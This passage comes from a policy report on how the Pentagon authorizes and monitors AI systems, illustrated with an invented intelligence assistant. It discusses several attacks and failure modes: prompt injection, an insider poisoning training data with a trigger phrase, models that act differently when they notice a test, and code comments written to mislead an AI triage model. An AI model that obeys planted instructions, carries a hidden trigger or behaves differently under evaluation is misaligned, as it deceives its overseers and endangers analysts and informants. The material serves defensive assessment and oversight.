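If the hypothetical headquarters installs a new model after the clean result, the formula gives no bound on the new model's failure rate, because the 300 trials tested only the old one. The new model may be better on average but worse at a task that matters to the analysts. It is somewhat reassuring if the supplier's earlier upgrades have all passed, but five good upgrades are only five observations, and even the two Gemini 4 models in Gray Swan's tests differed widely.

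The headquarters can still reuse the questions, the agreed answers and most of the attacks, which took the most work to prepare, so frequent testing is practical. If the invented assistant's supplier released a new model every two months, staff would have to judge six sets of 300 ordinary answers a year, which would take 150 hours in total. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes Hegseth's 30-day target for new models as an "AI Model Parity requirement". Each test would fit easily within those 30 days, provided the headquarters prepares it before the model arrives.

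However, reusing questions can make an assistant look more reliable than it is. Suppose staff try 10 versions of the system prompt, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent, and keep any version that completes 300 trials without a failure. Each version has a 4.9 percent chance of passing, but if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 40 percent. Staff should therefore use one set of questions to improve the assistant and keep another for the final test. They should also tell the official how many versions they tried.

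### Connecting the evidence to a claim

A test result is more useful when the official knows what it is meant to show. Kapusta and colleagues, of CDAO, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, propose building the evidence around a claim. For every system, the main claim is that it "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life, while it operates within its defined scope. Developers divide this into smaller claims and build an assurance case, a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a claim is true.

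The procedure has three phases. Developers first describe the mission, the users and foreseeable misuse, then decide which claims they need to support and what evidence would be enough. Next, they test the system, fix what fails and test again until the people responsible accept the main claim. After launch, they monitor the system, control changes to it and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever they identify a possible new risk.

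For the invented assistant, the main claim might depend on four smaller ones:

- Analysts get accurate answers with the necessary warnings.
- Planted instructions cannot cause an action that nobody requested.
- Restricted information reaches only people entitled to it.
- Staff will notice if performance declines.

The three tests in the earlier table support the first three claims, and the monthly check supports the fourth. An official could see immediately that a clean vulnerability scan does not support the first claim. In an ordinary authorization package, that gap is easy to miss among hundreds of completed controls.

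The proposal lets programs reuse evidence from existing safety and cybersecurity reviews, which could reduce duplicate testing. But it sets no required level of performance or acceptable risk and assigns no specific roles. Developers also set the criteria others use to judge their system, so a team that wants quick approval could choose claims that are easy to support. The hypothetical headquarters could guard against this by having the authorizing official approve the claims and pass marks before testing.

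Kapusta and colleagues expect that clear, consistent requirements will speed up approvals. This is plausible, since unclear expectations contributed to every long delay in the survey of 20 authorization projects. But they describe the procedure only at a high level, report no trial on a real system, and acknowledge that programs will need more detail to use it.

### The assessment framework Congress ordered

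Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write a framework of department-wide standards for assessing AI models. The online archive AGORA reproduces the law in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The Pentagon had to set up a team under its chief digital and AI officer by 1 June 2026. The team must finish the framework by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must use it to assess all major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

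The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation requirements and time periods for validating models. The team must also set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use, the main idea behind mission-specific testing. To meet some of the requirements, the Pentagon will be able to use other agencies' assessments, which might include results from testing under Executive Order 14409. But section 1533 does not require an authorizing official to consider the results before signing an ATO.

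A "major" system must, among other conditions, have at least 500 users a year in the department. The hypothetical assistant has 200, so the Pentagon would not have to assess it under this rule, even if the analysts used it to choose targets. An assistant that helped 5,000 clerks book travel could qualify if a breach of the connected system would do serious enough harm. The number of users is a poor measure of how much damage a wrong answer can do. The team's general guidelines for evaluating future models could still cover smaller systems.

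By early December 2026, no public report had confirmed that the Pentagon had set up the team. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in October that CDAO, which has to lead the team, faced problems with staffing and collaboration in its work on responsible AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, CDAO officials counted 378 AI uses across the department in February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only 3 of its 10 authorized posts at that time.

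The Pentagon could still meet its 2027 deadline despite these figures, because the team will include representatives of the military services, the combatant commands and the chief information officers as well as CDAO's staff. But assessing systems is harder than writing standards, and the Pentagon has only seven months between the framework deadline and the assessment deadline.

### Automated red teams

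A red team attacks a system the way a real opponent would, so that its owners can find weaknesses before an opponent does. Good human red teams are scarce because their members need to understand the technology, the mission and current threats. Carroll proposes using AI agents to do this work continuously. Once a system met a short list of critical controls, officials would stop treating the remaining controls as a checklist. The agents would attack the system throughout its life, often without warning, and compliance staff would retrain to check the results.

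For the hypothetical assistant, such a red team could write new planted instructions every night and try them on a copy of the system. This would help the headquarters keep up with new attack methods and test a new model much faster.

But a red team doesn't measure the assistant's failure rate. If 3 of 10,000 attacks succeed, the success rate is 0.03 percent, yet a real attacker would use one of the 3 that work. A month without successful attacks is also hard to interpret, because either the assistant has become safer or the red team is weak. The headquarters could test the red team by leaving a few known weaknesses in the test copy and counting how many it finds. The headquarters would still need to test the assistant with ordinary questions to catch mistakes that involve no attacker.

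Carroll suggests paying for the red teams either by setting aside a fixed percentage of each program's budget or by having program managers include a specific amount in their cost estimates. Congress would have to appropriate the money either way, and Carroll rates the proposal as hard for policymakers to carry out. A percentage would be simple, but it would give expensive programs the most testing even when cheaper ones carried more risk. If the hypothetical assistant cost $500,000 a year, a 1 percent levy would provide only $5,000 to test a system that can read informants' reports. An estimate based on the possible harm would be better, although program managers would have a reason to keep it low.

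Carroll acknowledges that staff might trust the automated results too readily or stop thinking for themselves, and that the AI agents could be wrong, but responds that checklist reviews already have similar problems. The comparison is fair, but an automated red team is also an AI agent with hacking skills, and a mistake in its restrictions could turn it against the system that analysts are using. It should therefore work on an isolated copy of that system.

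Carroll wants to experiment with a "reciprocity agent" that would gather security assessments from across the government and pass newly discovered weaknesses to each program's red team. A headquarters could quickly learn that a cloud service it uses has a flaw. But the agent would need access to a huge amount of information about weaknesses in government systems, so anyone who broke into it could learn where to attack many of them.

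Carroll proposes that a joint task force control the agent, that the names of systems and units be hidden, and that people review data before it leaves the system. Trials would begin with low-impact, unclassified systems and permanently exclude nuclear command systems. Hiding names would help less if an unusual combination of software still identified the system. It would be safer to share information about flaws in common products, such as a cloud service or a model, and keep details of successful attacks on a particular mission at the headquarters that found them. Other programs would sometimes have to rediscover the same weakness, but a single break-in would expose far less.

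### Changing missions, scarce data and models that notice the test

A mission-specific test loses value when the mission changes. Staff at the hypothetical headquarters could compare their monthly sample of analysts' questions with the kinds they had tested, and write new tests when too many questions were of other kinds. In a crisis, analysts might need to use the system in a new way before anyone could prepare a test. The official, who is accountable for the decision, could then approve the new use for two weeks and record in writing that no test evidence supported it.

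Good test data can also be scarce. Kapusta and colleagues warn that programs may need more than they can feasibly collect, which leaves testers unable to cover every foreseeable use and rare situation. The hypothetical headquarters has plenty of reports, but its analysts need time to agree on the correct answers to test questions. If two analysts each spent 20 minutes on every question, preparing 300 questions would take 200 hours of work. The headquarters would also have almost no real examples of a kind of crisis that has happened only twice.

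Staff can write fictional reports to fill the gaps, or have a language model write them. Fictional reports tend to be tidier than real ones, so the assistant may make fewer errors on them. Staff should test it on a small set of real reports and on similar fictional ones, and give the fictional trials little weight if the failure rates differ much. Classified test data have one advantage over public benchmarks in that the supplier cannot train its model on questions it has never seen.

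The hardest objection to answer is that a model may behave differently during a test. It might be more careful than usual if it recognizes an artificial question or an obviously planted instruction, or more reckless if it treats its surroundings as unreal. Even a developer with full access to its own models can struggle to establish how they interpreted a test. Anthropic, for example, had to revise its explanation of the break-ins.

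The hypothetical headquarters can make its test harder for the assistant to recognize by rerunning analysts' real questions on a copy of the system, with the usual prompt and tools. It can also check a random sample of answers from daily use against the same standard as the test. If the assistant failed 1 percent of test questions but 4 percent of comparable questions in daily use, and the samples were large enough to rule out chance, the official should stop relying on the test. The model's behaviour might have changed, or the questions might have been badly chosen, but either way the approval would be based on the wrong failure rate.

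This comparison would probably miss a planted behaviour with a rare trigger, since the trigger might never appear in the 3,000 trials or the months of spot checks. Limits on what the assistant can read and send would still reduce the damage.

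## Security baselines written for AI systems

The hypothetical headquarters had to choose its own tests and pass marks, and another headquarters with a similar assistant might choose much weaker ones. A published baseline would give both the same starting point. The Pentagon, MITRE and NIST have each tried to write one for AI, but people who work on authorization use "baseline" to mean three different things.

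### Three meanings of baseline

A control baseline is the set of controls required for a category of system. A configuration baseline is the approved record of how a system is set up. A behavioural baseline is a measured record of how the system normally behaves.

A system can match two of these baselines and depart from the third. Suppose the hypothetical assistant has every required control, and its weights, system prompt and search settings match the approved record. If reports from a new region cause it to omit warnings twice as often as before, only a behavioural baseline will reveal the change. Conversely, patching a server changes the configuration, but the assistant's answers may stay the same.

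A control in NIST's catalogue requires a configuration baseline, so nearly every authorized system has one. The catalogue calls for behavioural baselines less directly. One control calls for monitoring accounts for atypical usage, which is only possible if someone knows what usage is typical. The DoD guide recommends that control for AI models in use, but does not explain how to establish what is typical for a model.

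### How an overlay changes a control baseline

An overlay is a published adjustment of a control baseline for one kind of technology or use. According to NIST, whoever writes one can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and set parameters, the blanks a control leaves for each organization to fill in. For example, the control on vulnerability scanning leaves the frequency blank, and an overlay for AI could set it to "at deployment and after every significant change of model".

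A single program can make the same adjustments for itself, which is called tailoring. The advantage of an overlay is that many programs can share it, so a vendor can prepare its evidence once and a second authorizing official knows what the first one asked for.

An overlay also has to fit the baseline it is applied to. The Pentagon takes its baselines from Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems, which covers classified systems. NIST's planned AI overlays assume that an organization has already adopted NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems. Both baselines draw their controls from the same catalogue, so the invented headquarters could still use a NIST overlay, but it would first have to check which of the assumed controls its own baseline lacks.

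### What the Pentagon, MITRE and NIST have written

The tables in the DoD guide cover four stages: design, development, use and monitoring. For each stage, one table lists threats with a general remedy, and another lists controls and marks whether each applies to the infrastructure, the model or both. The second version, from July 2025, added the marks for models.

The tables list many more controls for areas where ordinary software security is strong than for those where AI differs most. The development table has about 200 controls and enhancements (optional additions to a control), while the monitoring table has five. The development table also applies 33 general engineering principles to models, including "reduced complexity", but the guide does not explain how to reduce the complexity of a model with billions of weights. The monitoring table applies trend analysis only to the infrastructure,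 so a team that followed it literally would look for gradual changes in its servers but not in its model's answers, although drift is usually gradual. The guide calls the tables a "reasonable starting point" and leaves programs to choose what applies.

SAFE-AI, the April 2025 MITRE framework by Kressel and colleagues, has a shorter list of controls and is easier to use. It lists 100 controls and divides an AI system into four parts: the environment, the AI platform, the models and the data. For each threat, a table explains the danger, names controls for the relevant parts and describes the remaining risk. The framework also gives assessors who know the RMF but not AI specific interview questions, with expected answers. This should help the inexperienced assessors whom Carroll describes. But the expected answers are public, so program staff could memorize them, and assessors still have to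 check that the system works as the staff claim.

NIST's project is the newest and least finished. It began in August 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems and was renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026 because of the September executive order on terminology. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five use cases: generative AI such as language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

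Only predictive AI has a draft, and it is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. Its two examples are software that predicts when machinery will fail and software that screens job applicants. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the outline, it moved that goal to the third quarter, which ended in June, but as of October 2026 the project's page listed nothing newer than the outline. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

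The volume on agents is last in the planned order. The hypothetical assistant would need the generative AI volume from the start and the agents volume once it could send messages, but the project's page has no public draft of either. SAFE-AI covers agents under the heading "excessive agency", but its advice includes requiring human approval for all actions. With 200 analysts, that would produce so many requests that people would click "allow" without reading them.

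### Poisoned training data in the three documents

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. The DoD guide distinguishes adding false examples from altering existing examples or their labels. It also describes a related attack that alters the learning process itself.

Suppose the hypothetical headquarters trains its model further on 20,000 summaries written by its own analysts. An insider adds 100 false ones, which teach the model to omit a certain ship whenever a report contains a particular phrase. The three documents lead an assessor to different checks.

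| Document | Controls for this threat | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's guide | No separate list; the text on model development suggests integrity checks, code review, supplier notices, audit review and monitoring | Whether the training files match an approved fingerprint, and who last changed them |
| SAFE-AI | Boundary protection, secure transmission, input validation, monitoring, removal of unneeded functions, limits on what people can do without logging in | Whether someone without an account can add a summary, and whether the software rejects a doctored one |
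| NIST's outline | Automated monitoring of data sets and of attempts to poison them; quality metrics for training data | Whether an unapproved change raises an alert, and whether the model met its metrics before use |

An insider with a valid account could pass many of these checks. If the false summaries were already in the files when staff took the fingerprint, the fingerprint would match. SAFE-AI acknowledges the related weakness that the data staff use as a standard for validation may be incomplete or unrepresentative.

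Provenance tracking is more useful here because it records where each summary came from. All three documents mention it, but none links it directly to data poisoning. The guide lists it under design, SAFE-AI puts it in separate rows on supply chains, and NIST's outline proposes it but does not yet give guidance. An assessor who looked up only "data poisoning" in SAFE-AI's table would miss it.

With provenance records, the assessor could pick summaries at random and trace each one to its author and the original report. Only 0.5 percent of the summaries are false, so a sample of 50 would have about a 22 percent chance of including at least one. The assessor would need a sample of about 600 for a 95 percent chance, and would still have to notice that the ship was missing. A better approach would be to have software check every summary for an author and a source, so that the assessor could spend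 time on the ones that fail.

None of this would help if the poisoning happened at the supplier, where nearly all of the training takes place. Kressel and colleagues note that vendors train commercial language models on huge data sets that they describe poorly. NIST plans to connect its controls for AI developers to existing guidance on protecting the components of a model, which might eventually give the headquarters specific requirements to put in a contract. The common vocabulary is also still changing. The outline relies on the 2025 edition of NIST's list of attacks on AI, but Hamin (2026) published a draft of a new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in November.

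### A behavioural baseline for the invented assistant

SAFE-AI suggests recording normal behaviour so that staff can recognize tampering, but its table of threats gives no ranges. The DoD guide leaves its thresholds for later. The hypothetical headquarters would therefore have to set these numbers itself.

Staff could start with 200 fixed test prompts and frozen copies of the reports needed to answer them. Before launch, they would run the set 20 times on the approved version of the assistant and count wrong answers and missing warnings. Suppose 6 prompts fail every time, 20 each fail in one run out of ten, and the other 174 never fail. The average is 8 failures per run.

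The tolerated range should be wide enough to allow for luck. Prompts that always fail or never fail add no variation, so only the 20 uncertain ones matter:

variance = 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8

standard deviation = √1.8 ≈ 1.3

Three standard deviations on either side of the average give a range of 4 to 12 failures. A common shortcut assumes that each of the 200 prompts has the same 4 percent chance of failing. That would give a standard deviation of 2.8 and allow up to 16 failures, so a version that failed 14 times would pass. The 20 repeated runs make the baseline more sensitive without adding prompts.

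Staff can easily detect changes in the assistant with the frozen reports, but they can't detect drift caused by new reports that way. They also need rates from daily use, which they can take from the logs.

| Measure | Source | Approved version | Tolerated range | First action outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and missing warnings | 200 fixed prompts | 8 | 4 to 12 | Rerun, then test the approved version |
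| Planted instructions that the model follows | 100 fixed attacks | 6 | 10 or fewer | Switch off messaging |
| Questions the assistant cannot answer | Daily use | 10 percent | 7 to 13 percent | Read a sample of the questions |
| Files opened per question | Daily use | 3 | 2 to 5 | Look for new tasks or a search fault |
| Messages held for an analyst to read | Daily use | 2 percent | 4 percent or less | Check the recipients |

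The numbers are invented, but the headquarters and its authorizing official should agree before launch on the action for each range. If the assistant fails 15 of the fixed prompts, staff run the approved version on the same machine. If that version still fails about 8, a change to the assistant probably caused the extra failures, and staff can go back to the approved version while they investigate. If the approved version also fails 15, the cause is probably something both versions share, such as the hardware or the program that marks the answers.

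An unusually good result also needs attention. If the assistant suddenly fails only 2 prompts, it may have improved, but the marking program may have broken, or someone may have tuned the assistant on the test prompts.

Five measures checked every day would set off about five false alarms a year if each range extended three standard deviations either side of the mean and the results followed a normal distribution. Staff could investigate each of those. Fifty measures would set off about one a week, and staff would be more likely to start ignoring the alarms.

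The greatest weakness of a behavioural baseline is that it detects changes from the original behaviour but doesn't show whether that behaviour was acceptable. If the supplier's model was poisoned before approval, the planted behaviour is part of the baseline.

Rare events are also hard to see in rates. The 200 analysts ask about 10,000 questions a week, so one message that exposes an informant would barely change any average in the table. The headquarters therefore still needs the access rules that block such a message.

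Daily rates can also change for good reasons. In a crisis, analysts might ask longer questions about an unfamiliar country, and the assistant would open more files and find fewer answers. These changes would set off alarms when the analysts were busiest. Even so, it is safer to keep the original normal range and have the official approve any new one. If staff recalculated the range every month from recent use, an attacker or a slow decline could shift it a little at a time.

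### What Congress has required

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, could turn some of this optional guidance into requirements. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must address threats such as prompt injection, tampering with models, data leaks, supply chain attacks and malicious code hidden in model files. It must also set training requirements for staff and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

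Section 1512 also required a review of the department's existing practices and a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify security gaps and assess the risks of AI software that staff use without authorization.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is mainly about contractors. It requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, and a change to contracting rules so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host this AI must follow the framework. The framework must cover data poisoning, insider threats, tampering and theft. For the most capable systems, contractors must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress set no deadline for the framework, but it required a progress update, which was also due on 16 June.

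It is unclear whether the Pentagon met any of the three dates. The department can send a report or an update to congressional committees without publishing it, so a lack of news would not be evidence of a missed deadline. The DoD guide could supply much of the policy's content, but it is mostly advice and is too old to be the Pentagon's response to the act.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build on existing frameworks as far as possible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its programme for checking contractors' security. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the department was reviewing contractors' comments before revising the programme. Section 1513 does not mention the separate framework for assessing AI models under section 1533, so a vendor could face two sets of requirements for the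 same model unless the Pentagon coordinates them.

### A longer checklist or a shared minimum

Critics of the RMF could object that an overlay only lengthens a static checklist, and the existing documents give them good evidence. SAFE-AI changes the preparation, selection and assessment steps of the RMF but leaves monitoring largely as it was. NIST's outline adds explanatory text to all 11 of its sample controls, but it sets a parameter for only one, vulnerability scanning, and does not reword any requirement. A program could meet every control in these documents and still not detect that its AI assistant had begun to leave out warnings.

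NIST describes its controls as "flexible and customizable", and that flexibility is part of the difficulty. Carroll found that authorizing officials want different things and seldom write them down. With a shared minimum, vendors would know what to prepare before signing a contract, and officials who know little about AI would have a reason to ask about planted instructions as well as firewalls. A shared minimum would also protect officials who refused a weak system despite pressure from a commander.

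This is a good argument for a minimum, but the three documents do not yet provide one. NIST says organizations are not required to use its overlays, MITRE's framework is not government policy, and the Pentagon's guide lets each program select from its tables. Two headquarters could follow the same guide and end up with almost no AI-specific controls in common. The policy under section 1512 is most likely to change this because it must apply across the department.

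The objection is also weaker against overlays in general than against the current drafts, because an overlay can require ongoing work even though it is a fixed document. The sample parameter for scanning already calls for a new scan after each significant change to a model. Under the text added to another control in NIST's outline, organizations should not deploy a model that fails to meet quality metrics. An overlay could go further and require a program to measure the model's behaviour before launch, repeat the measurement on a schedule and after every change, and tell the official when a result leaves the agreed range.

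Such a requirement would add one item to the checklist and could replace several that reveal little about a model. The overlay should not prescribe the test prompts, because each mission needs its own and suppliers could train their models to pass a published set.

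## Continuous and accelerated authorization

Under an ordinary ATO, a program would still have to send every significant change back to the authorizing official, even if an overlay required it to keep measuring its model. Continuous authorization (cATO) avoids most of these reviews. The government approves the way a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the team can then release each new version that passes the agreed checks. According to Carroll, the idea first made news in 2018, when Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, began releasing updates this way.

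### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a memo from its chief information security officer, requires three competencies:

- **Continuous monitoring.** Staff track every control in the system's baseline, including inherited ones, and show the results on a dashboard that the authorizing official can watch. Automated checks should run as close to real time as feasible.
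- **Active cyber defence.** Staff can respond to an attack while it is happening, together with the teams that defend the Pentagon's networks. Scanning and patching alone are not enough.
- **A secure software supply chain.** Programmers build the software on a platform that follows an approved design, so that every release goes through the same automated security checks.

A system must have an ordinary ATO before it can receive continuous authorization. Its authorizing official and the security chief of its service or agency submit the request to the Pentagon's chief information security officer, who decides. The approval has no expiry date and lasts as long as the system meets the standard. The ordinary ATO stays in force, so the authorizing official still accepts the system's risk.

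The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, which Carroll dates to 2024, excludes any system whose ATO has a finding rated high or very high. The invented assistant's weakness to planted instructions has no complete fix, so if an assessor rated that weakness high, the assistant could stay ineligible indefinitely. An assessor who gave more weight to the limits on what the assistant can send might rate the same weakness moderate.

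In October 2024, more than two and a half years after the memo, the Pentagon's security chief said that the department had not yet awarded any cATOs but had "three really good candidates", according to MeriTalk. That was the Pentagon's last public count. It is old, but it suggests that continuous authorization was never an easy way to avoid the RMF.

### A release of code and a release of weights

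Suppose the hypothetical headquarters runs its assistant on a platform with a cATO, and a programmer fixes the fault that caused the tanker mistake by making the search program's passages overlap. Software scans the new source code for common errors, lists the libraries it uses and attacks a running copy. Each check blocks the release if the result falls outside the agreed limits. If the new version passes every check, the platform installs it, and monitoring software can shut it down if it behaves abnormally. Analysts could have the fix the same afternoon, without a new signature.

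If the supplier then releases a new model, the weights can take the same route, but the checks reveal much less.

| Check | New search program | New model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of the source code | Finds common programming errors | Covers only the code that runs the model |
| List of components | Names each library, so staff can look up its flaws | Names the model as one item |
| Automated attack on a running copy | Finds openings in the program | Finds openings in the web page and server, not faults in the answers |
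| Monitoring after release | Can stop a program that acts abnormally | Does not react to a wrong answer delivered in the normal way |
| Yearly test by outside attackers | Covers the version then in use | Covers one model out of six if the supplier releases one every two months |

A model that followed planted instructions in 30 of 100 attempts could pass every automated check in the table. When programmers test ordinary code, they can usually specify the correct output in advance and expect it every time. An equivalent check for a language model has to count failures over many trials and compare the total with a limit that someone has chosen.

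The headquarters could add such a gate because, under the criteria, each organization sets its own risk tolerances. The platform would hold new weights until they had passed the mission-specific tests and stayed within the behavioural baseline. People would still have to mark some of the answers, so releasing a model would take days instead of an afternoon. That is slower than the cATO's designers intended for code, but much faster than waiting months for an official's decision.

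Frequent releases also give bad versions more chances to get through. Suppose staff make 50 changes a year to the prompt, settings and weights, 1 in 50 makes the assistant seriously worse, and the gate catches 80 percent of those. One bad version would reach analysts every five years on average, or every two and a half years if the pace of change doubled. Frequent releases may still be safer than an ordinary ATO if staff notice the problem within days and restore the old version. If nobody measures the assistant's answers after release, the faster pace only adds risk.

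The criteria also cover software that a team builds in one place and installs in another, such as a Navy ship with its own ATO. The development and installation sites need agreements for delivering the software and returning test results. For a model on SIPRNet, classified test results would reach an unclassified development team slowly or not at all.

### Losing a continuous authorization

The Pentagon can revoke a cATO if monitoring reveals poor security, careless practice leads to an incident, or officials become less willing to accept risk. Under the criteria, the network's defenders or the assessor can start a review when a problem exceeds the agreed thresholds. The chief information security officer then decides whether to revoke.

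A system whose cATO is revoked can keep running under its original ATO if the authorizing official agrees, and the memo describes the cATO as a privilege that a system can lose temporarily. This makes sense when a team has let its monitoring lapse. It is less suitable when the system itself is dangerous, because the original ATO may describe software that no longer exists. After two years of weekly releases, the assistant would be about 100 versions past the one the official examined.

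The repair would also have to go through the slower procedure just when the headquarters needed it most. If the assistant exposed an informant, the authorizing official would therefore have to act on the ATO itself, whose conditions for withdrawal would still apply after the cATO was lost.

The Pentagon promised in 2025 to write criteria for continuous authorization of AI systems. In July 2026, the Department of War's *Library*, its public list of policies, included the 2022 memo, the general criteria and an implementation guide, but no criteria specific to AI. The department also publishes guidance on an internal site, so AI criteria may exist there, but a vendor outside the government still could not prepare for them.

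### A new construct on top of the old framework

On 24 September 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which extends the thinking behind continuous authorization to all Pentagon systems. The construct has five phases, shown here with an example of what each might involve for the invented assistant.

| Phase | What the Pentagon wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
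| Design | Engineers build security into the architecture | Ordinary software, not the model, enforces access to reports |
| Build | Engineers carry out the design, and the system reaches initial operating capability | The first 20 analysts start using the assistant |
| Test | Testers validate and stress the system before full operating capability | Assessors run the three mission-specific tests |
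| Onboard | Staff switch on automated monitoring at deployment | The assistant's logs go to the network's defenders |
| Operations | Dashboards and alerts support a fast response | Staff investigate a rise in blocked messages |

The order of the phases creates a risk when the system is a language model. Initial operating capability normally means some users have a working system, but comprehensive testing comes later. The first 20 analysts could be using the assistant on restricted reports before anyone has checked whether it discloses their contents. The authorizing official could avoid this by requiring the disclosure test in the build phase.

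The construct also has ten tenets: automation, critical controls, continuous monitoring and authorization, DevSecOps (combining development, security and operations), cyber survivability, training, shared services and inheritance, operationalization, reciprocity, and cybersecurity assessments. "Critical controls" means identifying the controls that matter most, and "operationalization" means giving everyone concerned a nearly live view of the risk. Much of the list was already in the RMF or the cATO memo, and none of the tenets is specific to AI.

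The Pentagon presented the construct as the RMF's successor, but a year later the construct had replaced little of the binding procedure. In July 2026 the public library still listed the RMF instruction and guides to using the RMF in different kinds of procurement, but no instruction for the construct. The DoW's September 2026 software instruction still relies on authorizing officials, ATOs and Assess Only. The construct's own training tenet, quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, is to better train "Risk Management Framework practitioners".

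Carroll considers the construct the most comprehensive reform so far, but wrote in August 2026 that it was too early to assess and that the Pentagon might have unpublished plans for it. Carroll expects it to help cloud software on established platforms most, and sees little benefit for newcomers or for AI that runs on equipment in the field. A program manager applying today should still prepare an RMF package.

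The announcement names no new official to accept risk, so the authorizing official keeps that job. It does point to a faster response when a system proves unsafe. Georgianna Shea, the think-tank critic who doubted that the construct changed much, told Breaking Defense that letting network defenders disconnect systems in real time could remove a critical capability at a key moment. Shery Thomas, a Navy technology official, told GovCIO Media & Research about a milder response, in which a system would react to an anomaly by itself to "lower the temperature" until a person could decide. For the hypothetical assistant, software could prevent most of the possible harm by blocking all outgoing messages while analysts kept searching reports.

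### Reciprocity by default

Pentagon policy already encourages officials to reuse one another's assessments, but Carroll points out that officials gain nothing by trusting each other's work. In Carroll's drone example, an Army official agrees to review an Air Force package for a very similar use, then rejects it over its format, controls and methods. The Pentagon's chief information officer can settle such disputes, but the program manager builds a second package to avoid the wait.

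Congress has pushed for more reuse of security approvals and analysis. The defence act for fiscal 2023 created a "presumption of adequacy" for unclassified cloud services, which lets one agency rely on another's approval. The act for fiscal 2025 told the Defense Department to write a policy requiring officials to accept security analysis from other parts of the department. Carroll notes that current guidance still calls for "careful consideration" of each system, which a cautious official can treat as a reason to repeat the review.

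Carroll proposes making acceptance automatic for defined classes of system. If a system met a standard set of critical controls, a valid ATO from any military or intelligence official at the right classification level would let every service use it at once. Exceptions, such as nuclear command systems, nuclear submarines, piloted next-generation fighters and some older technology, would go on a published "no list", and officials would have to argue for adding a system to it. Automated red teams would then look for weaknesses wherever an accepted system ran.

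Two of Carroll's other recommendations would make this easier. Officials would publish their critical controls and areas of authority, so vendors would know the standard before signing a contract. Vendors would also submit evidence in OSCAL, a NIST format that software can read and transfer between packages. Carroll considered letting officials keep their own forms and having AI translate between them, but expected errors to increase as the forms diverged.

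The proposal would work well for infrastructure, where a second official learns little by repeating the inspection. It fits language models less well, because automatically accepting the same technology would assume that the new people and mission made no important difference.

It would also multiply a risk that somebody had accepted only once. Suppose the first headquarters' official accepts a 1 percent chance a year that the assistant exposes an informant, and 40 other headquarters then install it. If each has the same independent chance, the probability of at least one exposure among those 40 in a year is:

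1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33 percent

No official would have accepted that figure. The chances also would not really be independent, since an attack that works on one copy might work on all of them.

Carroll's exceptions are mostly expensive platforms, and they probably would not include a text assistant, even one that read informants' reports. A better list would also be based on the harm a failure could cause. Officials could accept the infrastructure evidence automatically but require a new test and a short signed decision whenever a model will handle restricted sources or support targeting.

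Under Carroll's proposal, the authorizing officials and chief information officers would watch the red teams' results after a system spreads and step in if a program ignored a growing danger, but Carroll does not name one person who would accept the risk at each new unit. To encourage prompt repairs, Carroll also suggests automatic removal of systems whose owners leave known weaknesses unfixed, bonuses for contractors who fix them quickly, and security records that follow managers from job to job. All three measures depend on somebody finding the weaknesses first.

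### The Army's Project Gatekeeper

Vendors usually learn late whether their software will satisfy an assessor. The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026, lets them find out before they bid for a contract. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a vendor uploads code to an isolated area of the Army's software platform, which tests it against Army standards in nearly real time. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants companies to get a "green check mark" within minutes. At launch, users needed a Pentagon access card, but the Army plans to open the service to people with an ordinary government web login.

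This addresses the complaint in Carroll's study that newcomers lose months discovering what officials want. David Wright, the chief architect at the Army's software centre, said the idea was "not to lessen the security requirements" but to give vendors immediate feedback. In the case of the invented assistant, a vendor could correct faults in the search program long before the headquarters chose a supplier. The check mark would provide little evidence about the model's answers, for the same reasons that the code checks in a cATO provide little.

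Opening the service to the public could let an attacker with an account submit slightly different versions of malicious code until one passed, and so learn what the Army's scanners miss. The Army could limit this risk by verifying who its users are, showing them less detail about each result and watching for repeated submissions with small changes.

The Army also plans to add leading AI models to combine the security reports and help decide which faults to fix first. The code could contain text written to mislead such a model, such as a comment that calls a serious flaw harmless. The ordinary scanners' results should therefore count even when the model ranks them low.

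In the remarks that Mitchell reports, Chiulli and Wright did not explain who accepts the risk after a green check mark, or who withdraws the mark if the software later proves unsafe. The mark can only be evidence for an authorizing official, but a busy official might treat it as the decision.

### Rules for code that AI writes

AI can also speed up authorization indirectly by helping teams write fixes faster, so that they can close an assessor's findings sooner. The September 2026 instruction encourages this but classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". The code must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for security or safety. For the hypothetical assistant, those functions would include the software that decides which reports an analyst may see.

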